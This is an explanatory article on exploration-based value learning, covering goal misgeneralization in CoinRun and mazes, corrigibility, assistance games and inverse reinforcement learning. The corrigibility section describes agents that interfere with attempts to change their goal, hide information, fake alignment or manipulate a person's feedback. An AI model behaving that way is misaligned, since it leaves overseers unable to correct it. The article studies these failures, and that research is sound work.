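# Exploration-based value learning: letting an agent try out possible goals so that feedback picks the intended one

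## Why feedback can fit several goals at once

Exploration-based value learning is an approach within AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to pursue what their designers or users intend. In ordinary training, feedback measures how well a system did in the situations it met, and several different goals can require the same behaviour in all of them. The feedback then fits each of these goals equally well, so something else determines which one the system ends up with. Exploration-based value learning looks for situations in which the candidate goals require different behaviour, and uses feedback from those situations to choose between them. Researchers have studied versions of this idea through theorems and simulated games, and recently with language models.

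### Environments, rewards and exploration

Most of this work uses terms from reinforcement learning, a way of training programs by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment, and each action moves the environment from one state to another. The agent's policy gives the probability of each available action in every state. A reward function assigns numbers to states or actions. In the "cliffworld" of *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), the reward is -100 for walking off the cliff, +50 for reaching the goal, and -1 for every other step, so a shorter route to the goal gives a higher total reward. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward, and usually runs in episodes, which are separate attempts that each start afresh.

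A reward function is a formal statement of a goal. Feedback is any information the learner receives about that goal, such as reward numbers, a person's choice between two answers, or a demonstration. It always comes from particular situations, so a cliffworld agent that has never gone near the edge has no feedback about falling, even though the reward function assigns falling a definite value.

To find out where the reward is, an agent has to explore by trying actions that do not look best given what it knows. The simplest way is to choose some actions at random. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the ε-greedy rule as taking the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with probability ε. Boltzmann exploration is a smoother variant that gives promising actions a higher chance than poor ones.

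Novelty bonuses steer the agent towards unfamiliar states. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) describes the general form, in which the agent receives the environment's reward plus a bonus that shrinks as it visits a state more often. For example, if the bonus is one divided by the square root of the number of visits, the first visit adds 1 and the hundredth adds 0.1. Such bonuses help where rewards are rare, but they also change what the agent is rewarded for. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists biased behaviour among their weaknesses, along with the "noisy-TV problem", in which the agent gets stuck at a source of endless random novelty, such as a screen of static.

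Random actions and novelty bonuses are normally used for across-episode exploration, in which the training algorithm gathers varied experience to improve later training, even if the agent scores worse in the current episode. In within-episode exploration, a policy explores to score well in the current episode. For example, an agent in an unfamiliar maze might look down a corridor before committing to it.

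### The coin at the right end

The standard example of feedback that fits two goals comes from CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents cope with levels they have not seen before. A character starts at the far left of a level, a single coin lies at the far right, and obstacles in between kill on contact. Collecting the coin is the only source of reward. A level ends when the character collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps. A program generates as many levels as the experimenter wants.

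In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural-network agents on 100,000 levels of the game for 200 million time steps. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10, and the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but they generally ran straight past the coin to the end of the level.

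This is goal misgeneralization, in which a model stays competent in new situations but pursues a proxy goal. A proxy goal differs from the intended one but leads to the same behaviour in most of training. Here the intended goal was "get the coin" and the proxy was "go right". More exploration inside the training levels would not have helped, since going right led to the coin in every level.

In three studies, the coin had little or no effect on what the agents did. An agent running right will hit some coins by accident, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that could not see the coin would hit it. Their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than such an agent would. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found nearly identical rewards whether the coin was visible or invisible. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and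 colleagues (2023) later found that a standard agent collected 59.13% of moved coins, while a script that always heads right collected 55.50%.

"Go right" was only one of the proxies that fitted the feedback, since the agents might instead have been heading for the end wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent went through it and kept going right in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. But the "critic", the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so the same feedback had produced two different proxies in one agent.

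In goal misgeneralization, the feedback is correct but underspecified. Shah and colleagues use this to distinguish it from cases where the designer wrote a flawed reward function. In one of their examples, an assistant learns to book flights from Alice's past choices. It scores each flight with a weighted sum of the cost, the number of stops and whether any leg is at night (1 if so, 0 if not). Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3. In one past list, she chose a non-stop night flight at cost 7 over a one-stop night flight at cost 4 and a one-stop day flight at cost 8. Under her weights, these flights score −10, −12 and −13, so her choice ranks first. Under the weights 1, −5 and 2, which would fit someone who likes expensive night flights, they score 9, 1 and 3, so the same flight ranks first. These weights also reproduce her choice from the other past list. Both sets fit because each list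 had only one non-stop flight, and both penalize stops heavily enough to rank that flight first. Alice's choice from a list with two non-stop flights, a cheap one by day and an expensive one at night, would have distinguished the two sets of weights.

A distinguishing environment is one where pursuing the proxy and pursuing the intended goal lead to different behaviour. In CoinRun, any level where the coin isn't at the end qualifies. Langosco and colleagues added some of these levels to training. With randomly placed coins in just 2% of the levels, the agents became much better at pursuing the coin at test time, and more randomization helped further. Shah and colleagues instead varied the range of coin positions. When the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level, and they describe this as preventing the misgeneralization.

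The 2% figure does not apply to every task. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and these agents still went to that corner when the cheese was moved. Placing the cheese at varying spots in a region around the corner during training made them do this less, but they kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

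These experiments are now several years old and used small agents, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still explains goal misgeneralization with the moved coin. Research has since turned to predicting which of the goals that fit the feedback an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in mazes, some on one goal and some on two in succession. They then offered each agent pairs of objects in 276 new combinations. In about 90% of the pairs held back for checking, a single score per object correctly predicted which one an agent would reach more often. Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, and goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second.

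Agents do not always prefer shape, though. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Designers can use some regularities to predict which goal an agent will learn, but they should not expect one ranking of features to hold across set-ups.

### What one distinguishing level is worth

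A small calculation shows why the moved coins matter so much. Suppose a learner is trying to work out which goal its designer intends, and it has two reward hypotheses, "go right" and "get the coin". Both are candidate reward functions that fit the feedback so far. The learner starts with odds of 4:1 for "go right", which is a reasonable bias because proxies tend to be easier to learn than the intended goal, and a direction is simpler to learn than an object.

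Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they assign to the new evidence. When the coin is at the right end of the level, both hypotheses predict the reward equally well, so this ratio is 1. After 100,000 such levels, the odds are still 4:1.

Now the learner meets a level with the coin elsewhere, and receives feedback on which behaviour is right. The feedback is correct 90% of the time, and here it favours going to the coin. This feedback had a probability of 0.9 if the coin is the intended goal and 0.1 if going right is, so it multiplies the odds for the coin by 9, from 1:4 to 9:4. The same feedback on a second such level raises the odds to 81:4.

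| Evidence so far | Odds, "get the coin" to "go right" | Probability of "get the coin" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1:4 | 20% |
| 100,000 levels, coin at the right end | 1:4 | 20% |
| The same, plus one distinguishing level | 9:4 | 69% |
| The same, plus two distinguishing levels | 81:4 | 95% |

More data of the same kind does not help, then, however much of it there is. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, state the condition exactly. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one, and training on such a level never penalises a policy for pursuing the proxy optimally. When two objectives share the same optimal policies in all training situations, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls the result "goal-environment ambiguity".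 The experiments fit the arithmetic. Shah and colleagues drew their training levels from a pool of almost a hundred million, a thousand times the number that Langosco and colleagues used, and with the coin at the end of every level they got the same failure. (They also used a different training algorithm, so this is not a controlled comparison.)

The real agents needed many more than two distinguishing levels, about 2,000 (2% of 100,000). Part of the reason must be that an ordinary reinforcement learner has a single policy, rather than a set of hypotheses with a probability for each, and training adjusts that policy in proportion to the reward it gains or loses. An agent that always runs right still collects every coin in the other 98% of levels, so training gives it only a slight push to change.

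Shah and colleagues found a purer case in a grid world where an agent earns reward for apples, loses it when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields for protection. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and so collected fewer apples. Shields never earned reward in training, which was evidence against "always prefer shields", but a policy with that preference still scored well, so training did not remove it. Training on 100-step episodes, which were long enough for the agent to see a world without monsters, fixed the problem.

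A learner with a single goal may also fail to use feedback that arrives later. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. In training, a partner that knew the order often showed the way. When the experimenters replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe its own reward throughout. Ideally, it would have noticed the penalties, left the partner and explored to find the right order. Its training had never required this kind of within-episode exploration aimed at the goal.

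### The general scheme and what it requires

The calculation suggests that an agent should hold several reward hypotheses instead of one, seek situations where they imply different behaviour, and get feedback there. It can then discard or give less weight to the hypotheses that do badly, and repeat the process until the remaining ones lead to the same behaviour wherever the choice matters. This narrowing is called identification, and researchers who infer rewards from observed behaviour have formal results on when it can succeed. The agent doesn't need to choose between hypotheses whose differences would never affect an action of any consequence.

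Shah and colleagues discuss a related but more passive approach, in which a system keeps all the functions that fit its training data and defers to a human when they disagree. They expect that a system that acts only when all the functions agree may be too cautious to be useful, while one that averages over them will depend heavily on its prior. Actively seeking out the disagreements should ease both problems by shrinking the set of candidate goals. This works only if the intended goal is among the candidates, the agent can reach the situations that distinguish it from the others, the feedback in those situations is correct, and the testing doesn't take too many resources.

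The first condition follows from Bayes' rule, because a missing hypothesis has a probability of zero and no feedback can raise it. In CoinRun, for example, the permeable wall separated "go right" from "go to the wall" 114 times out of 114. A learner with only those two hypotheses would have become certain of one of them, even though neither was the intended goal.

Situations that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy are hard to find, because someone has to think of them or come across them by chance. In a game, moving the coin is easy once you know that its position matters, but Shah and colleagues point out that many features stay fixed throughout training without anyone noticing. Their example is a scheduling assistant, trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, that learned to book restaurants when it should have learned to arrange meetings wherever its user prefers. Ordinary weeks before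 2020 would not have exposed the difference. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that training can use distinguishing levels once a method has found them, but not that the designer knows those levels or the proxy beforehand. They say other methods may be necessary if none of the levels available before deployment are distinguishing.

The example depends heavily on the feedback being right 90% of the time. At 50%, the multiplier is 1 and a distinguishing level is worth no more than an ordinary one. Even at 90%, the first answer is wrong one time in ten, which moves the odds from 4:1 to 36:1 for "go right". Errors also have to be independent. If a person misjudges one moved-coin level because of a fixed misunderstanding, they will make the same mistake on a second, and the learner will grow confident in the wrong goal.

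Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that distinguishing levels give reliable reward, but acknowledge that reward functions may be faulty in such corner cases. Something like this may have happened with InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences, which gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues suspected goal misgeneralization, with "give an informative answer" as the proxy, but could not be sure. One of the model's developers guessed that the human ratings had been quite noisy for informative answers to harmful questions, where being informative conflicts with being harmless.

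Whether a test is worth running depends partly on the value of information, which is how much better an agent expects to do by learning something before it acts. A third distinguishing level would raise the probability of "get the coin" from 95% to a little over 99%, a much smaller gain than the first one brought, for the same effort. The decision also depends on what the test uses up or puts at risk. A test in a simulator takes some computing time, but elsewhere it may take a person's attention or do irreparable damage. Shah and colleagues built a world in which an agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back more slowly when fewer are left. The agent's early training fitted both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible", which lead to different behavior when the forest is nearly bare. In the versions where a bare forest never regrows, the agent cut down the last tree, and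 the feedback came too late to help.

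## A model that tries out goals to see which is right

In the CoinRun experiments, people decided to move the coin, and the agents learned from whatever levels they were given. In December 2019, before those experiments, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that a trained model would not, by default, seek out such situations itself. A model has reason to explore when doing so helps it reach the goal it already has, but not to check whether that goal is the right one.

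### The arrow and the exit

In Hubinger's example, a model learns to reach the exit of small mazes, where a green arrow always marks the exit. It then meets a larger maze in which the arrow is somewhere else. The model might fail to navigate the larger maze, or it might navigate well and go to the exit, as intended. It might also navigate well but go to the arrow, which is a case of goal misgeneralization and the outcome that worried Hubinger most. Even with the small mazes as examples, a human can be unsure which target is intended. One reader of Hubinger's description looked at the larger maze and could not tell whether the designer meant the exit or the arrow.

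Whether exploration helps here depends on what drives it. Older training algorithms explore by a fixed rule such as ε-greedy. With newer ones such as PPO (proximal policy optimization), the policy learns how to explore, usually with a small bonus for varying its choices. Hubinger thought learned exploration works better because good exploration depends on what the agent is trying to achieve. Ideally the agent would explore without a bonus, since better information would help it reach its goal.

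But such an agent explores only to serve its current goal. If the model has learned to pursue the arrow, it will try corridors and remember dead ends to get better at reaching arrows, but it won't visit both the arrow and the exit to see which is right. Hubinger called this capability exploration, as opposed to objective exploration, in which an agent explores to find out which goal is the intended one. Capability exploration alone can make matters worse, because it improves the model's navigation without changing its goal.

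Learned exploration is also harder to make safe. If a policy is safe without exploration, adding random actions keeps it safe on average as long as the environment is safe on average. Hubinger pointed out that this reasoning fails when one learned policy decides both how to explore and how to use what it finds.

### What a test is worth

Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the right target and 0 for reaching the wrong one. If it first visits both to learn which is right, it loses 0.1 but always ends up at the right target, for a total reward of 0.9. If it guesses instead, its expected reward equals the probability it gives to the more likely target.

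| Belief in the likelier target | Expected from guessing | Expected from testing first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.90 | Test |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.90 | Test |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 | Either |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | Guess |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.90 | Guess |

With these values, testing is worthwhile until the agent is 90% sure. The CoinRun learner that started with odds of 4:1 for "go right" was 80% sure, so it would test. In general, a test is worthwhile when the chance of being wrong, multiplied by the value of being right, exceeds the reward given up to run the test. If the right target gave a reward of 10 instead of 1, an agent that was 95% sure would test too, since it would expect to gain 0.5 and give up only 0.1. An agent that is certain would never test, however large the reward, because it sees no chance of being wrong.

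Hubinger's model belongs in the bottom row because its payoff doesn't depend on what its designer intended, not because it is overconfident. A model that has learned the arrow as its goal scores itself on reaching the arrow. Even if it knew that its designer meant the exit, that knowledge would not change how it scores itself, so it would have no reason to act on it.

An agent bases this calculation on its own beliefs, which may be wrong. An agent that is 95% sure the arrow is the intended target expects 0.95 from guessing, which is more than the 0.9 it would get from testing, so it guesses. If the intended target is actually the exit, it gets 0.

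### Three kinds of corrigibility

An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to keep it and no reason to question it. Researchers call a goal corrigible if people can update it through proper channels. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) explains why ordinary goals tend not to be corrigible. An agent that stops pursuing a goal is less likely to achieve it, so the agent may interfere with attempts to change the goal, or hide information that would prompt them. In the maze, visiting both targets would reveal that information.

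Hubinger distinguished three kinds of corrigibility, including indifference corrigibility and exploration corrigibility. An agent with indifference corrigibility does not mind if people change its goal. It would let its designers retrain it to go to the exit, but it would keep going to the arrow until they noticed the problem. Hubinger defined exploration corrigibility as indifference corrigibility plus objective exploration, meaning that the agent also looks for information that helps its designers correct it. It would visit both targets so that they could see the difference.

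With cooperation corrigibility, the agent is unsure which goal people want it to have. It visits both targets because it is trying to end up at whichever one they meant. The agent needs everything in exploration corrigibility, plus a goal that points to what people want. Hubinger thought designers could plausibly manage without that pointer. He also hoped that indifference and exploration together would help prevent deceptive alignment, in which a model acts as its trainers want so that they leave its goal alone.

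The properties are hard to combine, though. *Learning values versus indifference* points out that an indifferent agent is also indifferent to learning its goal. An agent that is uncertain about its values has an incentive to learn them, but it may also have an incentive to manipulate them.

For example, suppose that walking to the exit reduces the agent's reward by 0.3 and the arrow is right next to the agent. If the agent's goal is "whichever target the person names", persuading the person to name the arrow raises its reward from 0.7 to 1. If its goal is "whichever target the person wanted all along", persuasion gains it nothing and spoils its evidence about what that target is. So objective exploration is safe only if feedback reveals the goal without being able to change it.

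### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and later the first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, replied in the comments that Hubinger was confusing across-episode exploration with within-episode exploration. People write the algorithm that controls across-episode exploration, so the policy's goal does not affect it. Hubinger had also suggested that a model would naturally want its trainers to make it better at its current goal. Shah disagreed, because standard deep reinforcement learning optimizes behaviour within an episode and gives the policy no reason to plan for later ones.

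Hubinger accepted the distinction. He said he had mostly been thinking of online learning, in which a model keeps learning while in use and the two kinds of exploration are harder to tell apart.

Within-episode exploration, however, is common. When OpenAI trained agents to play the video game Dota 2, it varied the settings from game to game, and the agents learned to check how much health a monster called Roshan had in the current game. Shah saw no need for a separate mechanism to explore objectives, because an agent that is uncertain which goal is right will seek information about it when that information is worth the effort. This does require a well-specified distribution over goals, but capability exploration also requires a prior over what the agent might find.

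Shah added that designers can skip exploration if they supply the information another way, such as through human input. Shah and colleagues later did something similar by varying the coin's position in CoinRun. Another commenter noted that one existing method, in which people judged the hypothetical behaviours whose reward was most uncertain, already came close to objective exploration.

In January 2020, Hubinger restated his argument in Shah's terms. He wrote that within-episode exploration arises naturally, but designers have to provide an incentive for across-episode exploration and could get that incentive wrong. He called for research on when across-episode exploration gathers data that improves a model's goal, and when the data only makes the model better at pursuing the goal it already has. This version of the argument no longer relies on a model planning its own training, although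 Hubinger thought a model aware of the training process might be an exception.

One researcher replied that the boundaries between episodes would probably become obsolete, since people learn without them. Hubinger agreed and said his original worry applied to this case. If the two kinds of exploration merge, a model with its own goal will explore to achieve that goal, and something else has to make it gather data on whether the goal is right. Shah expected that even without episodes, there would still be a distinction between exploration that training rewards and exploration that it doesn't.

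### Assistance games

Shah used the assistance game to model an agent that is uncertain about its goal. In this game, a human and an assistant share a reward function that only the human knows at the start. Researchers introduced the game in 2014 as "hidden-goal MDPs" and in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning".

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, give a formal definition. A fixed distribution p(s₁, θ) supplies a starting state s₁ and a hidden parameter θ, which encodes the human's goal. At each step t, the human chooses an action aᴴ knowing the state and θ. The assistant chooses an action aᴿ knowing only the history of states and of both players' actions. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). The assistant's task is to maximize the expected value of

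R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where Rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The assistant has reason to ask questions and watch the human, though the definition doesn't require it to, because its reward depends on θ and the human's actions are evidence about θ. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* compares this setup to asking an AI to maximize a utility function that someone has written down, sealed in an envelope and locked away. The assistant also has no incentive to deceive the human into approving of its work, because its reward doesn't depend on approval.

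The maze becomes an assistance game if θ is either "arrow" or "exit" and a human walks alongside the agent. Suppose both goals are equally likely at first, and the human steps towards the target they want 90% of the time. One step towards the exit raises the agent's belief in the exit from 50% to 90%, the break-even point for a test. A second step raises it to almost 99%, so the agent no longer needs the test. But if the agent consistently misreads the steps, it will become just as sure of the wrong target.

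Shah's example of a trained agent that "kind of" explores the objective came from an experiment of this type. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained pairs of agents to collect objects on a five-by-five grid. Each grid held ten objects of two classes. The pair gained 1 point for each object they collected from the target class and lost 1 point for each object from the other class. One agent, the "principal", stood in for a human and was given the target class. The other agent, the assistant, was not given the target class and received no reward until the ten-step episode ended, so it had to infer the target from the principal's behaviour.

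On unseen test grids, the pairs scored 4.6 on average. A principal acting alone scored 4.0, and pairs in which the assistant could see the target scored 4.9. With a penalty of 0.4 points for each move the principal made, the pairs scored 3.6, of which the assistant earned 3.2. The principal hardly moved, and the assistant learned to infer the target even from the principal's lack of movement.

Some assistants sought information. In one version, each agent could see only the cells next to it, and the assistant followed the principal until one of the principal's moves revealed the target. In another, the assistant knew the target in half the tasks, so the principal could not tell whether the assistant needed help. The two agents resolved this with an exchange that nobody had programmed. An assistant that did not know the target walked into the principal's view, which worked as a question. The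 principal then moved until it could see the object, and took one more step towards it only if the assistant should collect it.

Woodward and colleagues also paired ten people with the trained assistants in a version with lemons and plums. People scored 4.2 with an assistant and 3.8 alone. In 12% of the games, the assistant inferred the wrong fruit and collected only that. Without those games, the average was 4.7, about the same as the 4.6 that assistants reached with the principals they had trained with. Woodward and colleagues attributed the wrong inferences to habits that each pair of agents had developed in training and that a human partner did not share.

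This supports Shah's main point that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce an agent that explores objectives within an episode, as long as the goal varies between episodes and the agent cannot see it. But there were only two possible goals, and both came up in training. The assistant learned to find out whether its partner wanted lemons or plums, but it could not consider that someone might want neither.

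### Where the uncertainty would come from

Hubinger agreed that an agent uncertain about its goals would explore them for the value of the information. He replied that this leaves the hard part unsolved, because it is not obvious what such an agent would look like, how to train one, or how to verify that you have one. He also thought it was unclear which distribution over goals to use, or how to learn it.

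These answers are compatible. Shah's argument describes what an agent does once it has the right uncertainty, and Hubinger asks how a trained model would come to have that uncertainty. In the maze, whether the agent tests depends on the probabilities it assigns to the targets. If it gives the exit a probability of 1%, it never tests, because a test reduces its reward by 0.1 and adds at most 0.01 in expectation. Spreading the probability over many targets also reduces reward, because the agent has more of them to visit. Visiting two targets reduced reward by 0.1, or 0.05 each. At that rate, if there are many equally likely targets, visiting all of them is better than guessing only if there are 18 or fewer. The limit would be roughly twice as high for an agent that stops when it finds the right one.

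Realistic tasks have far more possible goals than that. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game in Minecraft, in which an assistant helps a player build a house without knowing the design. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier assistance games. No assistant could test these one by one, but houses have regularities, so a few of the player's actions reveal a lot about the rest of the design.

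PPO could easily build a house when it knew the design, but it failed when the design was hidden. The first version Laidlaw and colleagues tried built none of the house, and the best of several adjusted versions built 7.2% of it. They believe the reward signal was too noisy. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that placing or breaking a block usually lost points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing.

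Laidlaw and colleagues got better results with a method that separates predicting the goal from acting on it. A neural network predicts rewards and the player's next actions, and a search algorithm uses these predictions to plan. In tests with a simulated player, this assistant built 27% of the house. The player's actions fell from 200 to 158, while the share of the house completed rose from 70.8% to 79.8%. Human players also needed fewer actions with the assistant's help, and it learned from their corrections. In one case, it built the walls too high, and after the player broke a single block, it removed the others above the correct height.

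This partly answers Hubinger's question. Researchers can train an assistant to handle uncertainty over a huge number of goals, although hiding the goal and applying a standard algorithm may not be enough. But Laidlaw and colleagues drew the goals from a collection of houses, and their test houses, though new to the assistant, came from the same collection. Nobody has a comparable collection of everything people might want from a general-purpose assistant.

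Recent proposals would have language models explore different motives during training. A more modest approach leaves the agent's goal alone and has it ask for help when it is unsure. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained an agent on ordinary levels and tested it on levels with moved coins. During the test, whenever the agent's uncertainty about its next action passed a threshold, it asked a second agent, trained on such levels, what to do.

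The agent collected more coins when it asked for help, even if it asked rarely. But it mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and seldom when it reached the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better than asking when unsure. Trinh and colleagues also tried a detector for anomalies in the agent's internal representation of the game. This did about as well as asking at random, and its requests showed no connection with the appearance of a misplaced coin.

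To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers directly on the moved-coin levels to decide when the agent should ask. The helper that could see the screen asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was there and never when it was not. The helper that could see only the agent's internal representation asked less often with the coin there (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), and tended to ask near ledges, where many of the coins were. They concluded that the agent's internal representation did not include the coin.

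The result comes from one game and one training algorithm, but it makes Hubinger's questions about how to get and verify the right uncertainty more concrete. An agent can be unsure about its next move without doubting its goal, so its uncertainty about moves is weak evidence of its uncertainty about goals. An agent also can't weigh "get the coin" against "go right" if its network does not register coins. Someone who knows the coin might matter has to choose levels that make the agent notice it.

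## Choosing environments that reveal a demonstrator's reward

A well-chosen situation also helps when the feedback is a person showing how to do the task. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the policy of a demonstrator, such as a skilled driver, and looks for a reward function that would explain it. This is useful when people can do a task well but can't write down everything that makes the result good. Most methods assume that the demonstrator acts optimally or nearly so.

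Behaviour in a single environment usually fits many reward functions. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent in a walled grid that always takes the shortest route to a square x. Only x may be rewarding, or another square, y, may carry a smaller reward that the agent collects whenever a shortest route passes through it. Watching the agent repeatedly walk the same grid would not show which is true.

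Moving the walls would reveal more about the agent's reward. In one new layout, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding too. In another, x is 11 steps away and y is 4, and the agent goes to y. If the agent values a reward 20% less for every step it has to wait, and no other square is worth anything, then y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, as much as x.

Amin and Singh proposed letting the learner choose the environments where the demonstrator acts. A psychologist does something similar when rearranging a mouse's maze, and an engineer can ask a driver to cross several kinds of terrain. The demonstrator's reward function stays the same across environments, while the connections between states and the effects of actions change.

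### Differences that matter and differences that don't

Some differences between reward functions never affect behaviour. Adding the same constant to every state's reward doesn't change an agent's choices, and neither does multiplying every reward by the same positive number. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and argue that a learner can ignore it. To compare reward functions, they put each one in a standard form by subtracting the lowest reward and dividing by the gap between the lowest and the highest. For example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states become (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). They prove that two reward functions have the same optimal policies in every possible environment exactly when their standard forms match.

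No experiment can rule out that a demonstrator is indifferent between all states. Every policy is optimal for an indifferent agent, so it could happen to act just like an agent with real preferences. Amin and Singh therefore count an algorithm as successful if it finds the right standard form for every demonstrator that is not indifferent.

Experimental unidentifiability means that reward functions with different standard forms fit the experiments so far, as with the squares x and y. More environments can remove it, and some linear algebra shows how. Let P_π be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the observed policy π, and let Pₐ be the same table for an agent that always takes action a. Let R be the list of rewards, I the identity matrix and γ the discount factor. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning, proved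 that π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − Pₐ)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the total discounted reward the agent earns from each state by following π. Multiplying it by P_π − Pₐ compares this reward for the states π leads to next with the reward for the states a would lead to. The inequality therefore means the agent could not gain by switching to a in any state.

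The experimenter knows everything in this formula except R, and each combination of state and action gives one linear constraint on R. Amin and Singh write K(E, π) for the set of reward functions, within fixed bounds, that satisfy all the constraints from environment E and policy π. Each constraint slices off part of the space of reward functions along a flat surface. After several experiments, the consistent set is the intersection

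K = K(E₁, π₁) ∩ K(E₂, π₂) ∩ …

which never grows and usually shrinks. The learner starts with every possible reward function as a hypothesis. Because the demonstrator is optimal, a single observation can eliminate a hypothesis for good, whereas the CoinRun learner with unreliable feedback could only lower its odds.

### Finding every reward by halving

If the experimenter can choose any effects for the actions, a simple algorithm that needs only two actions finds the reward function to any accuracy ε.

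The experimenter first looks for the best state by pairing up the states and letting the agent either stay where it is or move to the paired state. Whichever state the agent chooses must be at least as good as the other. One environment can test all the pairs at once, so each experiment halves the number of candidates.

Take four states A, B, C and D with the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4), which the experimenter does not know. The first experiment pairs A with B and C with D. The agent moves from A to B and from C to D, so B and D remain. The second experiment pairs B with D, and the agent moves to D. Two more experiments find the worst state, A, in the same way. (A thriftier experimenter could pair A with C during the second experiment and skip these two.)

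The experimenter then measures B and C against the best and worst states. To do this, the experimenter makes A and D inescapable and gives the agent two actions in B and C. One action stays put, and the other is a gamble that leads to D with probability q and to A otherwise. In standard form A is worth 0 and D is worth 1, so the gamble is worth q. If the agent gambles in B, then B is worth at most q, and if it stays, B is worth at least q. The experimenter starts at q = 0.5 and halves the range of possible values each time. B and C can have different values of q in the same environment.

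| Experiment | Gamble in B | Agent's choice | B lies between | Gamble in C | Agent's choice | C lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | Gamble | 0 and 0.5 | 0.5 | Stay | 0.5 and 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | Stay | 0.25 and 0.5 | 0.75 | Gamble | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.375 | Gamble | 0.25 and 0.375 | 0.625 | Stay | 0.625 and 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.3125 | Stay | 0.3125 and 0.375 | 0.6875 | Gamble | 0.625 and 0.6875 |

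For ε = 0.05, four halvings are enough. They leave a range 1/16 wide, so its midpoint is off by at most 1/32, or about 0.03. After eight environments, the estimate is (0, 0.344, 0.656, 1), close to the true (0, 0.333, 0.667, 1).

With d states, the number of environments grows only as fast as log(d/ε). A million states would need 20 experiments to find the best state, 20 to find the worst and still only four halvings, or 44 in all. The count is so low because each experiment shows what the agent would do in every state, which here means a million choices. Amin and Singh acknowledge that an experimenter often can't see the whole policy, since a person usually demonstrates one path from one starting point. They also consider it unrealistic that an experimenter could give actions whatever effects they choose.

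### Choosing from a limited set

An experimenter who can only build walls in a maze can't make an action jump from a bottom corner to a top one. For such cases, Amin and Singh propose greedy selection, which always picks the environment that should remove the most volume from the consistent set K. In the four-state example, suppose each reward could be anything from 0 to 1. The first experiment shows that B is at least as good as A, and D at least as good as C. Each of these facts halves the volume, so a quarter remains. The second experiment halves it again.

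The experimenter does not know beforehand what the agent will do, so the greedy rule scores each environment by its worst case, which is the smallest volume that optimal behaviour for any reward function in K would remove. It then picks the environment with the highest score.

Planning one step at a time works well here because experiments have diminishing returns. An experiment never removes more volume later than it would have removed earlier, since other experiments may already have eliminated some of the same reward functions. Amin and Singh use this to show that, from a starting volume V, the greedy rule needs at most n·ln(V/ε) experiments to come within ε of the volume that the best plan of n experiments can guarantee to remove. With V = 1 and ε = 0.01, it needs at most about 46 experiments to come that close to the best plan of ten.

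They tested the rule on mazes of 10 by 10 squares. One random square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The error was the largest gap between the true and estimated reward of any square, averaged over 20 runs. With a single maze, the error stayed above 5, even for the best of 100 random mazes and the best setting of the estimation method. With 25 mazes, greedy selection reduced the error to 0.27, while the better of two rules that picked mazes at random reduced it to 0.97. Greedy selection had matched that 0.97 after 16 mazes.

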